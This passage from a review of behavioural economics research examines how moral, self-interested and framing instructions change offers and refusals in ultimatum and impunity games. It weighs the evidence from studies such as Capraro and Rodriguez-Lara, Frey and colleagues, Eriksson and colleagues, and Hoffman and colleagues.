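The strangest result is that responders in the impunity game set higher minimums when told to do the right thing. The average rose from 3.39 to 4.23, and the share insisting on exactly half rose from 37% to 56%. They thus committed themselves to refusing more offers, even though refusing cost them money and could neither punish the proposer nor teach him a lesson.

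As the first section showed, neither inequity aversion nor spite can explain a refusal in the impunity game. The moral part of Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe's model can't explain one either. It counts against setting a minimum higher than a woman's own offer and makes no difference to a lower one, so it gives her no reason to set a positive minimum. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe acknowledge that morality involves more than asking what would happen if everyone did the same, and the impunity responders seem to have had something else in mind.

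One possible explanation is a wish not to take part in an unfair deal, whatever the consequences. A woman who feels this way turns down 2 pence out of 10 much as she might turn down money she believes someone got dishonestly. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara favour this kind of explanation, in which the instruction appeals mainly to moral concerns about loyalty, authority and purity rather than harm and fairness. They also cite an ultimatum experiment in which proposers could increase the amount to be divided by taking money from an NGO. Responders who learned that a proposer had done this were more willing to refuse an unfair offer. This suggests that people object to money obtained wrongly, although in the ultimatum game they may also have wanted to punish the proposer.

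Emotion is another possible explanation. In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), Yamagishi and colleagues reported that 30–40% of responders refused unfair offers in impunity games, compared with 60–70% in the standard ultimatum game. The rate in impunity games was similar when the proposer would never hear of the refusal. They argued that people refuse out of anger, and that being known to do so protects them from exploitation in the long run. But anger doesn't explain Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's results very well. Their responders set a minimum before seeing any offer, so they had nothing to be angry about yet, and it isn't obvious why a calm sentence about morality would make people angrier.

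Other experimenters have found far fewer refusals. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023), proposers chose between an equal split and an 80:20 split without knowing whether they were playing the ultimatum game or the impunity game. Responders knew which game it was, but had no reason to expect meaner offers in one than in the other because the proposers didn't know. Responders refused the unfair split 33.3% of the time in the ultimatum game and only 6.5% in the impunity game, although they reported being angrier about it in the impunity game.

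These low rates make even Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's baseline look odd. There, 37% of impunity responders demanded exactly half, so at least that many had committed themselves to refusing 2 out of 10. With the moral instruction, at least 56% had. The small sums may explain some of this, but the way responders were asked probably matters too. Buskens and colleagues' responders accepted or refused a specific offer, while Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara's named the smallest offer they would accept. Asking them to decide by what is morally right may have led some to answer as if asked how little a proposer can decently offer.

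The mistake would also cost little. In the impunity group with the moral instruction, 78% of proposers offered exactly half. A responder who insisted on 5 from those proposers would have lost money at most 22% of the time, and never more than 4 pence, so on average she would have lost less than a penny. The responders did accept a risk of losing money, but their answers may be closer to a moral judgement about offers than to a willingness to pay for one.

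This would also help explain the difference between the two games. In the impunity game, a responder can express disapproval of low offers without harming anybody else, but in the ultimatum game the same answer puts the proposer's earnings at risk. An experiment could check this by showing impunity responders an actual offer of 2 and having them accept or refuse it, with and without the moral instruction. If the instruction still produced more refusals, the case for a genuine moral motive would be much stronger.

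### Ten pence and one sentence

The pie in this experiment was a fifth of the participation fee. Sums this small could distort the results in opposite directions. Following a moral instruction costs bargainers little, which would exaggerate its effect. But being fair without one also costs them little, which would raise the baseline and leave less room for the instruction to increase fairness.

Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara acknowledge that the stakes were small, and defend them by citing a meta-analysis. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 comparisons between smaller and larger pies, with 3,233 participants. In the ultimatum game, the size of the pie made almost no difference to the share that people offered (an average effect of 0.017 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.14). Dictators gave a slightly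 smaller share of larger pies (an effect of 0.145 standard deviations).

This is decent evidence that ultimatum offers over 10 pence resemble offers over larger sums, although the smallest sums split in the meta-analysis's ultimatum games were 40 US cents in India and a dollar in the United States. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the experiment. Larney and colleagues looked only at offers and say their results don't apply to responders, who may be less willing to refuse when refusing loses them more money. Doñate-Buendía, Bejarano and García-Gallego (2023), in *Gender Identification and Stake Size Effects in the Impunity Game*, cite an ultimatum experiment by Andersen and colleagues in which refusals became rarer as the sums grew.

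Their own experiment found no such effect in the impunity game. About 12% of responders refused an offer of 20%, and the rate did not differ significantly between pies of 5 and 10 euros. But the larger pie was only double the smaller, and both were hypothetical. Participants had no real partner, and they all entered the same draw for 50-euro prizes whatever they chose.

The dictator results are the relevant ones for impunity proposers, because in both games the other player can't affect what the proposer keeps. Larney and colleagues found that the effect of stakes on dictators grew with the difference in stakes. Their fitted line implies that making the pie 100 times larger would lower the share given by about 0.44 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.37 by which the moral instruction raised impunity offers. Extending the line down to 10 pence is speculative, but it suggests that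 people playing for 10 pounds would offer a noticeably smaller share without the moral instruction.

The meta-analysis also doesn't show whether a moral instruction works as well for 10 pounds as for 10 pence. Larney and colleagues excluded data from people who had gone through a priming task or other manipulation before playing, since it might have altered their offers. Their pooled data are therefore evidence about how stakes affect ordinary play. The instruction's effect might shrink when doing the right thing becomes expensive. In the ultimatum game it might instead grow, because responders who are reluctant to refuse large sums make low offers more profitable, and the most profitable offer would then differ from the one the proposer thinks is right.

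The participants were also all Americans on a website for paid studies, and some may have encountered the ultimatum game before. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara tested only one wording, which they describe as a common form of moral persuasion in experimental economics. Its advantage is that players decide for themselves what is morally right. Telling them that half was the right offer might have had a larger effect, but it would have been harder to know whether they were following their conscience or obeying the experimenter. Even so, players learn from the wording used that the experimenter regards the decision as a moral one.

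Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment by late 2026. *Social preferences or moral concerns*, which appeared in October 2025, cites the paper for the correlation between morality and minimum acceptable offers, but its own estimates come from older data without a moral instruction. A repeat would be most informative with a larger sum to divide and proposers who know that the responder will accept 2 out of 10. The most profitable offer would then be 2, so a proposer who offered half after reading the instruction would give up 3.

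## Telling bargainers to mind their own interests

An experimenter can also use wording that directs players towards their own gain instead of morality. This won't necessarily make proposers offer less or responders accept more. A proposer who offers too little may end up with nothing, so it is in his interest to consider what the responder will accept. A responder may feel that it is in her interest not to let a stranger treat her badly.

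### Four groups in Utrecht

Frey and colleagues tested a self-interested instruction with 188 people, most of them students, at Utrecht University. Each person played ten ultimatum games in one role and then ten in the other, with a new anonymous partner for each game within a set. The pie was 20 points, worth one euro, and the smallest possible offer was 1 point. Responders saw an actual offer and accepted or refused it, but proposers never learned the answer.

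Before every decision, players in three of the four groups silently repeated a sentence twice. One group said "Let me keep my own interests in mind", another "Let me also think of the other person", and a third "Let me take some time to think calmly". The fourth group had no sentence and could decide at once. At the end, everyone who had been given a sentence could recall at least its gist. About 44% said they could engage with it well, while 24% had just been reciting it mechanically.

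The main results come from the first ten games, in which each group had 21 to 25 people in each role. A low offer here means 5 points or less out of 20.

| | Own interests | Other person | Think calmly | No phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer out of 20 | 5.6 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Offers of half or more | 15% | 46% | 18% | 23% |
| Offers of 1 point | 25% | 1% | 14% | 10% |
| Low offers accepted | 50% | 53% | 62% | 33% |
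| Satisfaction after a low offer, from 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The last two rows combine the results for offers of 1 to 5 points. They are a slightly rough guide because the four groups of responders didn't receive quite the same mix of low offers.

### Greedier offers that did not pay

Proposers who thought of the other person offered 1.6 points more than those with no phrase, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.016). Proposers who thought of their own interests offered 1.4 points less than those with no phrase, but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.070), and the data are compatible with any effect from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 0.1. Frey and colleagues conclude that these proposers behaved like those with no phrase, and suggest that proposers focus on their own interests anyway. That may be partly right, but a fall of 1.4 points is 7% of the pie, and an experiment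 with so few proposers could easily miss a real effect of that size.

The phrase seems to have made some proposers greedier without increasing their earnings. Across all four groups, responders accepted about 26% of the 1-point offers, so a proposer who tried to keep 19 points earned about 5 on average. They accepted 94% of the 6-point offers, which earned the proposer about 13. Offers of 8 or 9 were always accepted, and offers of 10 earned the proposer just under 10. The most profitable offer was therefore around 6, yet a quarter of the offers in the own-interests group were for 1 point. Among only the responders with no phrase, the most profitable offers were between 6 and 8.

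These proposers apparently took "my own interests" to mean the share they would keep if the responder accepted. They never found out whether she did, so they had no chance to correct this reading. Frey and colleagues found that the phrase a proposer was given made no reliable difference to his earnings, because smaller offers left him more if accepted but were rejected more often.

The right offer and the most profitable offer also differed much more in Utrecht than in the online experiment with the moral instruction, where half the pie was both. A proposer who split the pie equally gave up about 3 points compared with offering 6. Proposers with no phrase offered only 35% of the pie, so they had plenty of room to offer more.

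### Thinking about the other person's answer

Thinking of the other person might have raised offers because proposers cared more about the responder's earnings, or because they realised that she could refuse. Frey and colleagues think both happened. Offers of 1 point almost disappeared, which fits a fear of refusal. Twice as many offers were for half or more, which suggests concern for the responder because a proposer could have offered less and still been sure of acceptance. This second point is less convincing, because proposers didn't know how much was enough, and a nervous one might have offered 10 to be safe. Frey and colleagues suggest trying the same phrase in a dictator game, where the responder can't refuse.

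In *The Impact of Exchange Context on the Activation of Equity*, Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (2000) presented the ultimatum game as a sale, with the proposer as seller and the responder as buyer. They asked sellers to consider what choices their buyers would make, without appealing to kindness. Offers rose significantly, although in theory a seller who thinks the game through should offer less. Hoffman and colleagues explain that the prompt turned sellers' attention away from the logic of the game and toward a human being who might punish them.

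These experiments added to a larger set, reported in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, from which Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues had reached a similar view of generosity in general. Dictators made the most selfish offers of any treatment when they could be sure that nobody, including the experimenter, would know what they gave. Hoffman and her co-authors concluded that offers depend mostly on strategy and expectations about other people, and only a little on a private taste for equality.

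The results for the third phrase in Utrecht fit this account. Proposers who told themselves to think calmly offered 5.7 points, about the same as those who thought of their own interests. Frey and colleagues suggest that calm reflection led these proposers to the game theorist's conclusion that refusing money is irrational. If so, proposers offer less when they think harder about the game and more when they think about the other person. The lower offers with the calm phrase could also be due to chance (p = 0.097).

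A proposer who wants to earn as much as possible needs to think hard about the responder, so telling him to pursue his own interests does not conflict with reminding him of her. If the wording makes him forget her, he may act more selfishly and earn less.

### Why responders did not clearly accept more

A responder who cares only about money should accept every offer, so reminding her of her own interests ought to raise acceptance. Responders given the self-interested phrase accepted half of the low offers, compared with a third for responders given no phrase. This difference wasn't statistically significant after controlling for offer size (p = 0.128). The other-person phrase (p = 0.007) and the calm phrase (p = 0.001) both raised acceptance significantly.

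Frey and colleagues attribute this to what the responder is thinking about when she receives a low offer. If she thinks about herself, she feels the unfairness more sharply and refuses. If she thinks about the proposer, she may recognize that he also just wants to take some money home, and if she thinks calmly, she may see that 3 points are better than none. Responders' satisfaction seems consistent with this explanation. Those who thought of their own interests were the least happy with low offers, although the difference was significant only compared with the calm group (p = 0.025).

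The explanation is plausible, but it relies heavily on a result that may be uncertain. The estimated effect of the self-interested phrase was positive and about half as large as that of the calm phrase, and the difference between the two was not itself significant (p = 0.122). So the experiment doesn't show that the self-interested phrase failed where the others worked. It is also unclear whether the words themselves caused the rise in acceptance. Responders given a phrase had to wait at least six seconds before answering, and in earlier experiments responders who had to wait accepted more often. Frey and colleagues reply that a delay would have raised acceptance significantly in the own-interests group too. But acceptance in that group did rise, and with fewer than 25 responders in it, the experiment can't rule out that waiting contributed.

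The phrases "my own interests" and "the other person" are both vague. The first might remind one responder of money and another of her dignity. Frey and colleagues point out that a responder could respond to the second by excusing the proposer or by dwelling on his selfishness. In two earlier studies they cite, responders accepted more often when they imagined a good reason for a stingy offer and less often when they concentrated on the proposer's selfishness.

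### Phrases that wore off

The effects shrank as people played more games. In the first five games, proposers given the self-interested phrase offered 1.6 points less than those given no phrase, a statistically significant gap. In the next five, the gap was 1.2 points and no longer significant. The effect of the other-person phrase fell only from 1.7 points to 1.5. Among responders, the self-interested phrase lost most of its estimated effect in the second five games.

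The larger change came when people swapped roles. After the swap, average offers in the four groups ranged from 6.5 to 7.3 points, and no phrase significantly affected offers or acceptance. Frey and colleagues think that repeating a sentence 40 times is tiring and makes it lose its meaning, and that playing the other role had taught people something about the game.

The second reason fits the offers particularly well. Inexperienced proposers given the self-interested phrase offered 5.6 points on average, but those who had already been responders with the same phrase offered about 7.0. They had just spent ten games deciding which offers to refuse, so they may have learned that making a very low offer was not in their interest. If so, following the same phrase would mean offering more.

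### Goals to stay calm and to make money

Responders in Utrecht may have needed a more specific instruction. In *Self-Regulation in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Kirk, Gollwitzer and Carnevale (2011) gave students a goal before they received an offer. The researchers assumed that people refuse low offers on impulse, out of anger, and that controlling the impulse would help them take the more profitable option.

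In the first experiment, 68 students received an offer of 2 tickets out of 20 for a lottery with ten prizes of $20. If they accepted, the proposer got the other 18, and if they refused, each side got one ticket. The students believed that someone from an earlier session had made the offer, but the proposer did not exist. Half of the students first read the sentence "I will stay calm about the offer!" and wrote it out. Of these, 50% accepted, compared with 26% of the others.

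That is 17 of 34 people against 9 of 34, a difference that is only just statistically significant. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 46 percentage points. Kirk and colleagues also told only the comparison group to expect a series of offers, and people who expect better offers may be readier to turn down a bad one. Kirk and colleagues didn't measure anger at the moment of decision, so they can't show that the students who accepted were calmer.

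They chose a goal about calm because explicitly telling people to earn money or be fair might have revealed which answer the researchers wanted, a problem known as an experimenter demand effect. Their second experiment did include a goal about money. The 227 students in it each answered 11 offers of 2 to 10 tickets in a fixed order. Some had only a goal, and others also had a plan that linked the goal to a specific moment. Those with a plan for the money goal intended to tell themselves "This is an opportunity to make money!" whenever a picture of an envelope appeared on the screen, just before each offer.

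| Goal | Chance of accepting an unequal offer |
|---|---|
| Read each offer and decide (comparison group) | 45% |
| Suppress negative emotions | 46% |
| See the task as an opportunity to make money | 54% |
| Suppress negative emotions, with a plan | 57% |
| See the task as an opportunity to make money, with a plan | 60% |

These percentages follow from the statistical estimates that Kirk and colleagues published. They cover seven offers of fewer than 10 tickets, including two nearly equal offers of 9. Only the two groups with plans differed significantly from the comparison group, and the two kinds of plan worked about equally well.

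The money goal alone is the closest this experiment comes to a plain self-interested instruction, and its effect of about 9 points could be chance (p = 0.13). Kirk and colleagues interpret this to mean that a goal needs a plan to help when a decision is hard. But responders given the money goal with a plan did nearly the same thing as the Utrecht responders, since both groups said a self-interested sentence to themselves before each decision. In Utrecht, the phrase roughly doubled the odds of accepting a low offer, and in Kirk and colleagues' experiment the plan multiplied the odds by about 1.8. So the two results are more similar than their significance tests suggest. Kirk and colleagues had about 45 people in each group, roughly twice as many responders as Frey and colleagues.

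In a separate check, Kirk and colleagues asked 58 students who had read one of the five instructions whether the experimenter wanted them to accept low offers. The answers didn't differ between instructions, but with about 12 students for each, the check could have missed a moderate difference.

### Which choice is the impulse?

Kirk and colleagues treat making a profit as the aim of the game and any other motive as an intrusion. This is only one way to describe refusals, and some evidence counts against it. They describe an experiment in which Knoch and colleagues disrupted activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain associated with keeping to a goal. People whose right side was disrupted accepted many more unfair offers than people whose left side was disrupted, but their judgements of fairness did not change. This suggests that some responders are tempted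 to take the money and need self-control to act on their view of what is fair.

Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) compared responders who decided intuitively with responders who decided reflectively. Among people who usually give weight to others' earnings, those in the reflective group were more likely to accept unfair offers. Most of the more selfish people decided much the same either way. A phrase about thinking calmly could therefore have a large effect on one group of participants and almost none on another, and an average across everyone would hide this difference.

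### What people want and what they should do

Experimenters can also contrast motives by asking people to think about what they want to do or what they should do. O'Connor, De Dreu and colleagues (2002) did this in *What we want to do versus what we think we should do*, with three studies of such conflicts covering the ultimatum game and negotiation. People's behaviour followed what they wanted more closely than what they thought they should do, and taking one perspective or the other could significantly change what they did.

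In this line of research, "want" and "should" distinguish immediate satisfaction from prudence, not self-interest from morality. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, define a "want" option, such as pizza, as one that gives more satisfaction now, and a "should" option, such as salad, as one that gives more in total later. Bitterly, Mislavsky and colleagues (2015), in *Want-Should Conflict*, keep this definition and describe the "should" side of a person as concerned mainly with her long-term interests.

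Milkman and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people considered two ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave both sides the same amount. The other gave both sides more, but the neighbour gained most. Under this definition, the equal settlement is the "want" option, because it spares a person the immediate annoyance of getting less than the neighbour, and the larger, unequal one is the "should" option, because it leaves her with more money. People who rated the settlements one at a time preferred the equal one, while people who saw them side by side preferred the larger one.

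By the same reasoning, a responder who is offered 2 euros out of 10 wants to refuse and should accept. If O'Connor and colleagues' responders understood the words this way, the "should" perspective would have made them more willing to take low offers, just as a self-interested instruction would. Someone who heard "should" as a moral word might refuse and insist on a fair share, or might accept because she thought it wrong to cost the proposer his money.

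The two senses overlap even within this research. Milkman and colleagues count giving to charity and voting for a petrol tax as "should" choices, and one of the long-term benefits they mention is the pride a voter feels whenever she recalls her vote. A responder who refuses 2 euros on principle might feel the same pride long after she would have spent the money, so by their reasoning refusing could be the "should" choice after all.

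A proposer's prudent offer may also differ from the moral one. In Utrecht, the prudent offer was about 6 points out of 20, while the moral offer for someone who believed in equal shares was 10. A proposer told to offer what they "should" could take the word in either sense. Asking for the "morally right" offer removes at least that ambiguity.

### Cooperative and selfish negotiators

Negotiation researchers have a longer tradition of telling people what to care about. Cooperative instructions typically tell negotiators to consider both sides' results, and individualistic ones tell them to consider only their own. Unlike an ultimatum game, a negotiation often involves several issues, so both sides can gain from a good trade. If a buyer mainly needs early delivery and a seller mainly wants a high price, both can do well by agreeing on early delivery at a high price.

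In a review of such deals, De Dreu (2014) argues that good ones come from concern for one's own interests combined with respect for the other side. A negotiator who only wanted to please her partner might give in too early and never find the trade. Good intentions may also not be enough. Kirk and colleagues describe an experiment by Trötschel and Gollwitzer in which people divided up an island. Those with a cooperative goal and a plan to answer each proposal with a fair counter-proposal jointly earned more than those with only the goal or no goal.

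An ultimatum game has no such trades to find because the pie is fixed, and the players lose money as a pair only when the responder refuses. The estimates from Utrecht still show a similar pattern. When the responder had no phrase, the pair together earned about 17.5 of the 20 points if the proposer thought of the other person, and about 13.7 if he thought of his own interests. Most of the difference went to the responder. Proposers earned 9.4 and 8.8 points respectively, a gap too small to say which did better.

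### Both instructions in one experiment

Neither Frey and colleagues nor Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara, who ran the online experiment with the moral instruction, compared a moral instruction with a self-interested one. Frey and colleagues compared a self-interested phrase with one about the other person. Thinking about the other person is related to morality but different from it, since a proposer can think of the responder and decide that she will settle for 6 points.

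Offers with those two phrases differed by 15% of the pie. Offers from the group with no phrase fell almost in the middle, so neither phrase alone seems to account for the whole gap.

The two experiments can't replace a direct comparison of the wordings. The other-person phrase raised offers by 8% of the pie and the moral instruction by less than 2%, but the online proposers offered nearly half even without the moral instruction. The responders' results are even harder to compare, because only the Utrecht responders answered actual offers.

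## Naming the same act differently

Experimenters can instruct bargainers on what to consider before they choose, or they can give no advice and just label one of the available acts in a way that may make it sound decent, greedy or cruel. For example, they can tell a responder that she may "reject" an offer of 2 euros out of 10, or that she may give up her 2 euros to "reduce" the proposer's payoff by 8. Both wordings describe the same act, which leaves both players with nothing.

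Fehr and Schmidt's formula contains only amounts of money, so it predicts the same choice under either name. If people choose differently, either they care about something besides the payoffs or the wording changed how they understood the payoffs. This inference holds only if nothing but the wording changed. Some well-known experiments on wording also changed who owned the money at the start, how players got their roles, or what kind of answer they gave.

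### Rejecting an offer or reducing a payoff

Researchers often call the refusal of a low offer "altruistic punishment", because the responder pays to enforce a norm of fairness that benefits other people. They use the same term for punishment in the public goods game, where group members choose how much to put into a common project and can then pay to reduce the payoffs of those who put in little. Each euro spent on punishment usually costs the punished player three. In *Costly Punishment in the Ultimatum Game Evokes Moral Concern*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2017) asked whether players see the two acts as the same.

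One experiment used an offer of $25 out of $100. One group could accept or reject it. The other group could pay $25 to reduce the proposer's payoff by $75.

| Responder's choice | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the offer | 75 | 25 |
| Reject the offer | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the proposer's payoff alone | 75 | 25 |
| Pay 25 to reduce it | 75 − 3 × 25 = 0 | 25 − 25 = 0 |

The two versions match only because the offer is exactly a quarter of the total. If a responder rejects $40 out of $100, the proposer loses $60, or $1.50 for each dollar the responder gives up, so a three-for-one price would no longer produce the same result. All the responders in these experiments therefore faced a 3:1 split.

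Eriksson and colleagues ran five experiments with online workers in the United States. In the first, 392 people said what they would do with the imaginary $25. In the second, 168 people played for real money and were offered 50 cents out of $2. They thought another participant had chosen this split, but the experimenters allowed no other split. The third, with 198 people, was hypothetical again. In the last two, with 200 people each, participants said how they would interpret a refusal and whether it would be morally right.

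| | "Reject" | "Reduce" |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: refused (hypothetical) | 41% | 20% |
| Experiment 2: refused (paid) | 39% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: refused (hypothetical, loss wording in both) | 32% | 20% |
| Experiment 4: interpreted a refusal as punishment | 37% | 66% |
| Experiment 5: median moral rating of refusing, from 1 to 5 | 3 | 2 |

Calling the act "reduce" roughly halved refusals in the first experiment, a difference much too large to be chance. The second experiment, which used real money, found a smaller gap (p = 0.028). However, its groups were oddly uneven, with 66 people in one and 102 in the other, so they may have differed in something besides the wording.

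Eriksson and colleagues pointed out a confound in both experiments. The "reject" instructions said that the players would "not receive" the money, while the "reduce" instructions said that they would "lose" it. People generally mind a loss more than a missed gain, so the word "lose" might have discouraged them, whatever the act was called. In the third experiment, the "reject" group also read that both players would "lose the money". The gap shrank to 12 percentage points and fell just short of the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.053).

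With about 100 people in each group, that result is compatible with anything from no effect to one as large as in the first experiment. The share who chose "reduce" stayed at 20%, while the share who chose "reject" fell from 41% to 32%. The loss wording may have deterred some people from refusing, but chance could also explain a fall of that size. The three gaps are close enough that they could all be estimates of a single effect of around 17 points. Since only the third experiment removed the confound, 12 points is probably a better guess for the effect of the name.

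The two versions also differed in how they described the responder's money. In the first experiment, the "reduce" group could spend $25 that they "had earned in the experiment", while the "reject" group were considering money that someone had offered them. Responders may feel that they already own the earned money but not the offered money. This is still only a change in wording, but it involves more than the name of the act.

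### Why people held back

After they had chosen, participants in the first two experiments picked their main motive from a list. Among those who paid to reduce the proposer's payoff, 59% in the first experiment and 58% in the second said they wanted to punish the other player, compared with 22% and 38% of those who rejected the offer. Those who rejected the offer were more likely to say they wanted "to be fair" (29% and 46%) than those who reduced the payoff (21% in both experiments).

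The people who didn't refuse also gave different reasons depending on the wording. Of those who left the proposer's payoff alone, 26% in the first experiment and 31% in the second said this was the morally right thing to do. Nobody who accepted an offer gave that reason, although the payoffs were the same. Those who gave the moral reason made up 21% and 24% of everyone who read the "reduce" wording, enough to account for the whole fall in refusals.

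This doesn't prove that moral concern caused the fall, because people explained their choices afterwards. Someone who just wanted to keep the $25 could say that it would be wrong to reduce another person's payoff. That excuse is harder to use for accepting an offer. The third experiment partly guards against this problem, since everyone was asked for the best reasons for both options, including the one they had turned down. As the main reason not to refuse, 19% said that reducing seemed morally wrong, but only 4% said this about rejecting. Another 14% and 5%, respectively, said that it wasn't their role to punish.

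In the first two experiments, 8% of people who rejected the offer and none of those who reduced the payoff gave morality as their reason for refusing. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of calling refusals altruistic. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because "to be fair" was a separate answer on the list, and many people would consider being fair a way of doing the right thing. In the third experiment, 51% gave a fair outcome as the main reason to reject the offer, and 24% gave it as the main reason to reduce the payoff.

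### How right is it to refuse a quarter?

In the fifth experiment, participants rated whether refusing would be the morally right thing for them to do, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), instead of making a choice. The median rating was 3 when the act was described as rejecting an offer and 2 when it was described as reducing a payoff (p < 0.001). A supplementary experiment with another measure of moral judgement gave the same result.

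These ratings are hard to reconcile with Capraro's finding that 72% of people call half the morally right minimum to accept. Someone with that view apparently thinks it right to refuse a quarter, but a median rating of 3 means that at most half of the participants chose 4 or 5. Capraro's respondents were different people, but they came from the same online marketplace, and a gap of at least 22 points is too large to be sampling error.

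Both questions are normative and concern refusal. Capraro asks for an amount, and respondents can easily answer "half" without thinking about what happens to the proposer. They can also take the question to be about how little a proposer may decently offer. Eriksson and colleagues ask about an act, after describing what it does to somebody else, and the word "reduce" draws even more attention to the harm. People may therefore feel that offering a quarter is wrong and that wiping out the proposer's earnings in reply would also be wrong.

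The rating scale is also ambiguous. A participant who says that refusing is "not the morally right thing to do" may mean that it is wrong, or only that nothing requires it. Eriksson and colleagues say that people tended to see reduction as immoral punishment, which is a slightly stronger claim than a median of 2 can support. Even so, the same refusal of a quarter looked right, neutral or dubious depending on the question, so a moral judgement about the acceptance threshold can't be separated from how the experimenter asked for it. Predicting refusals from such judgements would require describing the act to both groups in the same words.

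### Claiming from a common pool

In *The claiming effect*, Larrick and Blount (1997) renamed the moves of both players. The first player claims part of a common pool instead of proposing a division. The second player sees this claim and then makes her own. If the claims fit within the pool, each player gets the amount claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing. When the first player claims 7 euros out of 10, a claim of 3 has the same result as accepting an offer of 3, and a claim of 4 has the same result as refusing it.

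Both players behaved more cooperatively with this description than with the usual one. Larrick and Blount also found that people judged the second player more harshly for claiming too much than for rejecting an offer. They saw claiming too much as more selfish, less rational and more vindictive. As in the experiment on "reduce" and "reject", responders refused less often under the description that made a refusal look worse.

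The payoffs were the same, but the change went slightly beyond wording. The second player named an amount instead of answering yes or no, and she could claim less than was left. She was also no longer replying directly to the first player. Larrick and Blount thought this mattered because a claim expresses disapproval only indirectly. A responder can tell the proposer more clearly that his offer is an insult by rejecting it.

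*Framing the Game* (2000) reports four studies in which bargainers could choose how to describe the game. Earlier research had shown that first players could expect to earn more by making a claim than by proposing a division. If they also claimed less for themselves, as Larrick and Blount's results suggest, the gain must have come from second players refusing less often. Yet across the four studies and three effects of wording, participants consistently failed to choose the description that would have earned them the most. Some cared about fairness and respect as well as money, and they were poor at predicting how the other player would react to each description.

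### Selling, and earning the right to sell

A label can also remove moral weight from an act. Keeping $8 of the $10 that an experimenter gave two people may seem greedy, but asking a buyer for a high price is normal for a seller. Hoffman and colleagues compared these two ways of presenting the ultimatum game in their experiments on property rights and anonymity.

The plain instructions said that $10 had been "provisionally allocated to each pair" and asked one player to propose a division. In the other version, a seller chose a price and a buyer then chose "BUY" or "NOT BUY". If the buyer accepted a price of $8, the seller got $8 and the buyer got $2; otherwise both got nothing. When players had not earned their roles, the sale description significantly lowered offers (p = 0.03, with 24 pairs playing the sale version).

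The same choices led to the same payoffs in both versions, but the wording differed in several ways. Hoffman and colleagues noted that the plain instructions implied that the money belonged to both players. The sale instructions did not imply this, and they also had players read their payoffs from a chart of prices. The experiment can't show which of these differences lowered the offers. In the later sale experiment in the previous section, offers rose when the instructions asked sellers to consider what their buyers would choose, so a sale doesn't always make people greedy.

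Hoffman and colleagues also let some players earn the role of proposer. Twelve people answered ten quiz questions, and the six with the best scores became the proposers or sellers. The instructions told them they had "earned the right" to the role. Earning the role lowered offers significantly with the plain description (p = 0.04) but not with the sale description (p = 0.21). The sale description had no significant effect among players who had earned their roles (p = 0.22). Together, the two changes reduced the share of proposers offering at least $4 from more than 85% in the plain game with unearned roles to less than 45% in the sale with earned ones.

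The proposers who earned their role really had won a quiz, so the wording was not the only thing that changed. Hoffman and colleagues considered the wording essential, though. They relied on an earlier pair of experiments by Hoffman and Spitzer, in which two people negotiated face to face over $14 and one of them, the controller, could take $12 if they didn't agree. All 12 pairs split the money equally when chance had picked the controller, but only 4 of 22 did when the controller had won a game and the instructions described the position as earned. Hoffman and colleagues admitted that participants could take such an instruction as a hint about what the experimenter wanted.

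The effect of the earned role now looks doubtful. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* (Demiral and Möllerström, 2020) reports three tests of it, two in the laboratory and one online, with over 1,250 participants in total, and none found the effect. The paper did not test the sale description, but its null results are a reason for caution about that effect too, since both effects came from the same small experiments and had similar p-values.

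### "I give you" and "I take"

A proposer who offers 3 euros out of 10 can say "I give you 3" or "I take 7", and both describe the same division. In *Framing the Ultimatum Game*, Sarlo, Lotto and colleagues (2013) showed people offers in both forms and recorded their heart rate and skin conductance as they decided.

The wording changed choices only among men, and only for the middle offer of 3 out of 10, which they accepted more often when the proposer "gave" than when he "took". Men's heart rate and skin conductance also rose together when they read "I take", as people's do when they face something unpleasant. The wording affected neither women's choices nor their bodily reactions. Frey and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the "give" wording raises acceptance in general, but the effect was much narrower.

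The effect also didn't reappear in *Framing the ultimatum game* (Tomasino, Lotto and colleagues, 2013), which used almost the same task with 17 men in a brain scanner. The researchers chose men because Sarlo and colleagues had found the effect in them. The men refused about 76% of offers of 1 euro, 52% of offers of 3 and 7% of offers of 5, and the wording made no significant difference to these rates (p = 0.56 for the overall effect). They did show more activity in the operculo-insular cortex, a brain region, when they read "I take". Tomasino and colleagues suggest that the experiment may have been too small to detect a change in behaviour, which is fair, since a study of 17 people could easily miss a modest one.

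A third study found the opposite pattern in men and women. Lotto (2022), in *Investigating the impact of offer frame manipulations on responders*, compared "the proposer keeps" with "the proposer offers". Acceptance rates didn't differ in the first two experiments. In the third experiment, which described the game in a more complicated way, the wording affected women but not men. The switch between the sexes may depend on details that nobody has identified, but it may also be noise. If these words affect responders, the effect is probably small and hard to predict.

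Other experiments on giving and taking changed more than the words. Leliveld and colleagues, whose work Tomasino and colleagues describe, put the chips either on the proposer's side, so that he gave some away, or on the responder's side, so that he took some. Proposers left the responder more when they had to take from her, but they probably felt that the chips on her side were already hers.

### Which offers would you reject?

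An experimenter can also change the verb in the question that players answer. Fabre, Causse and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Action Framing Manipulations On Ultimatum Game Players*, asked 188 responders about offers of 1 to 9 euros. One group marked the offers they would accept and the other marked those they would reject. Those who marked offers to reject had a higher minimum acceptable offer.

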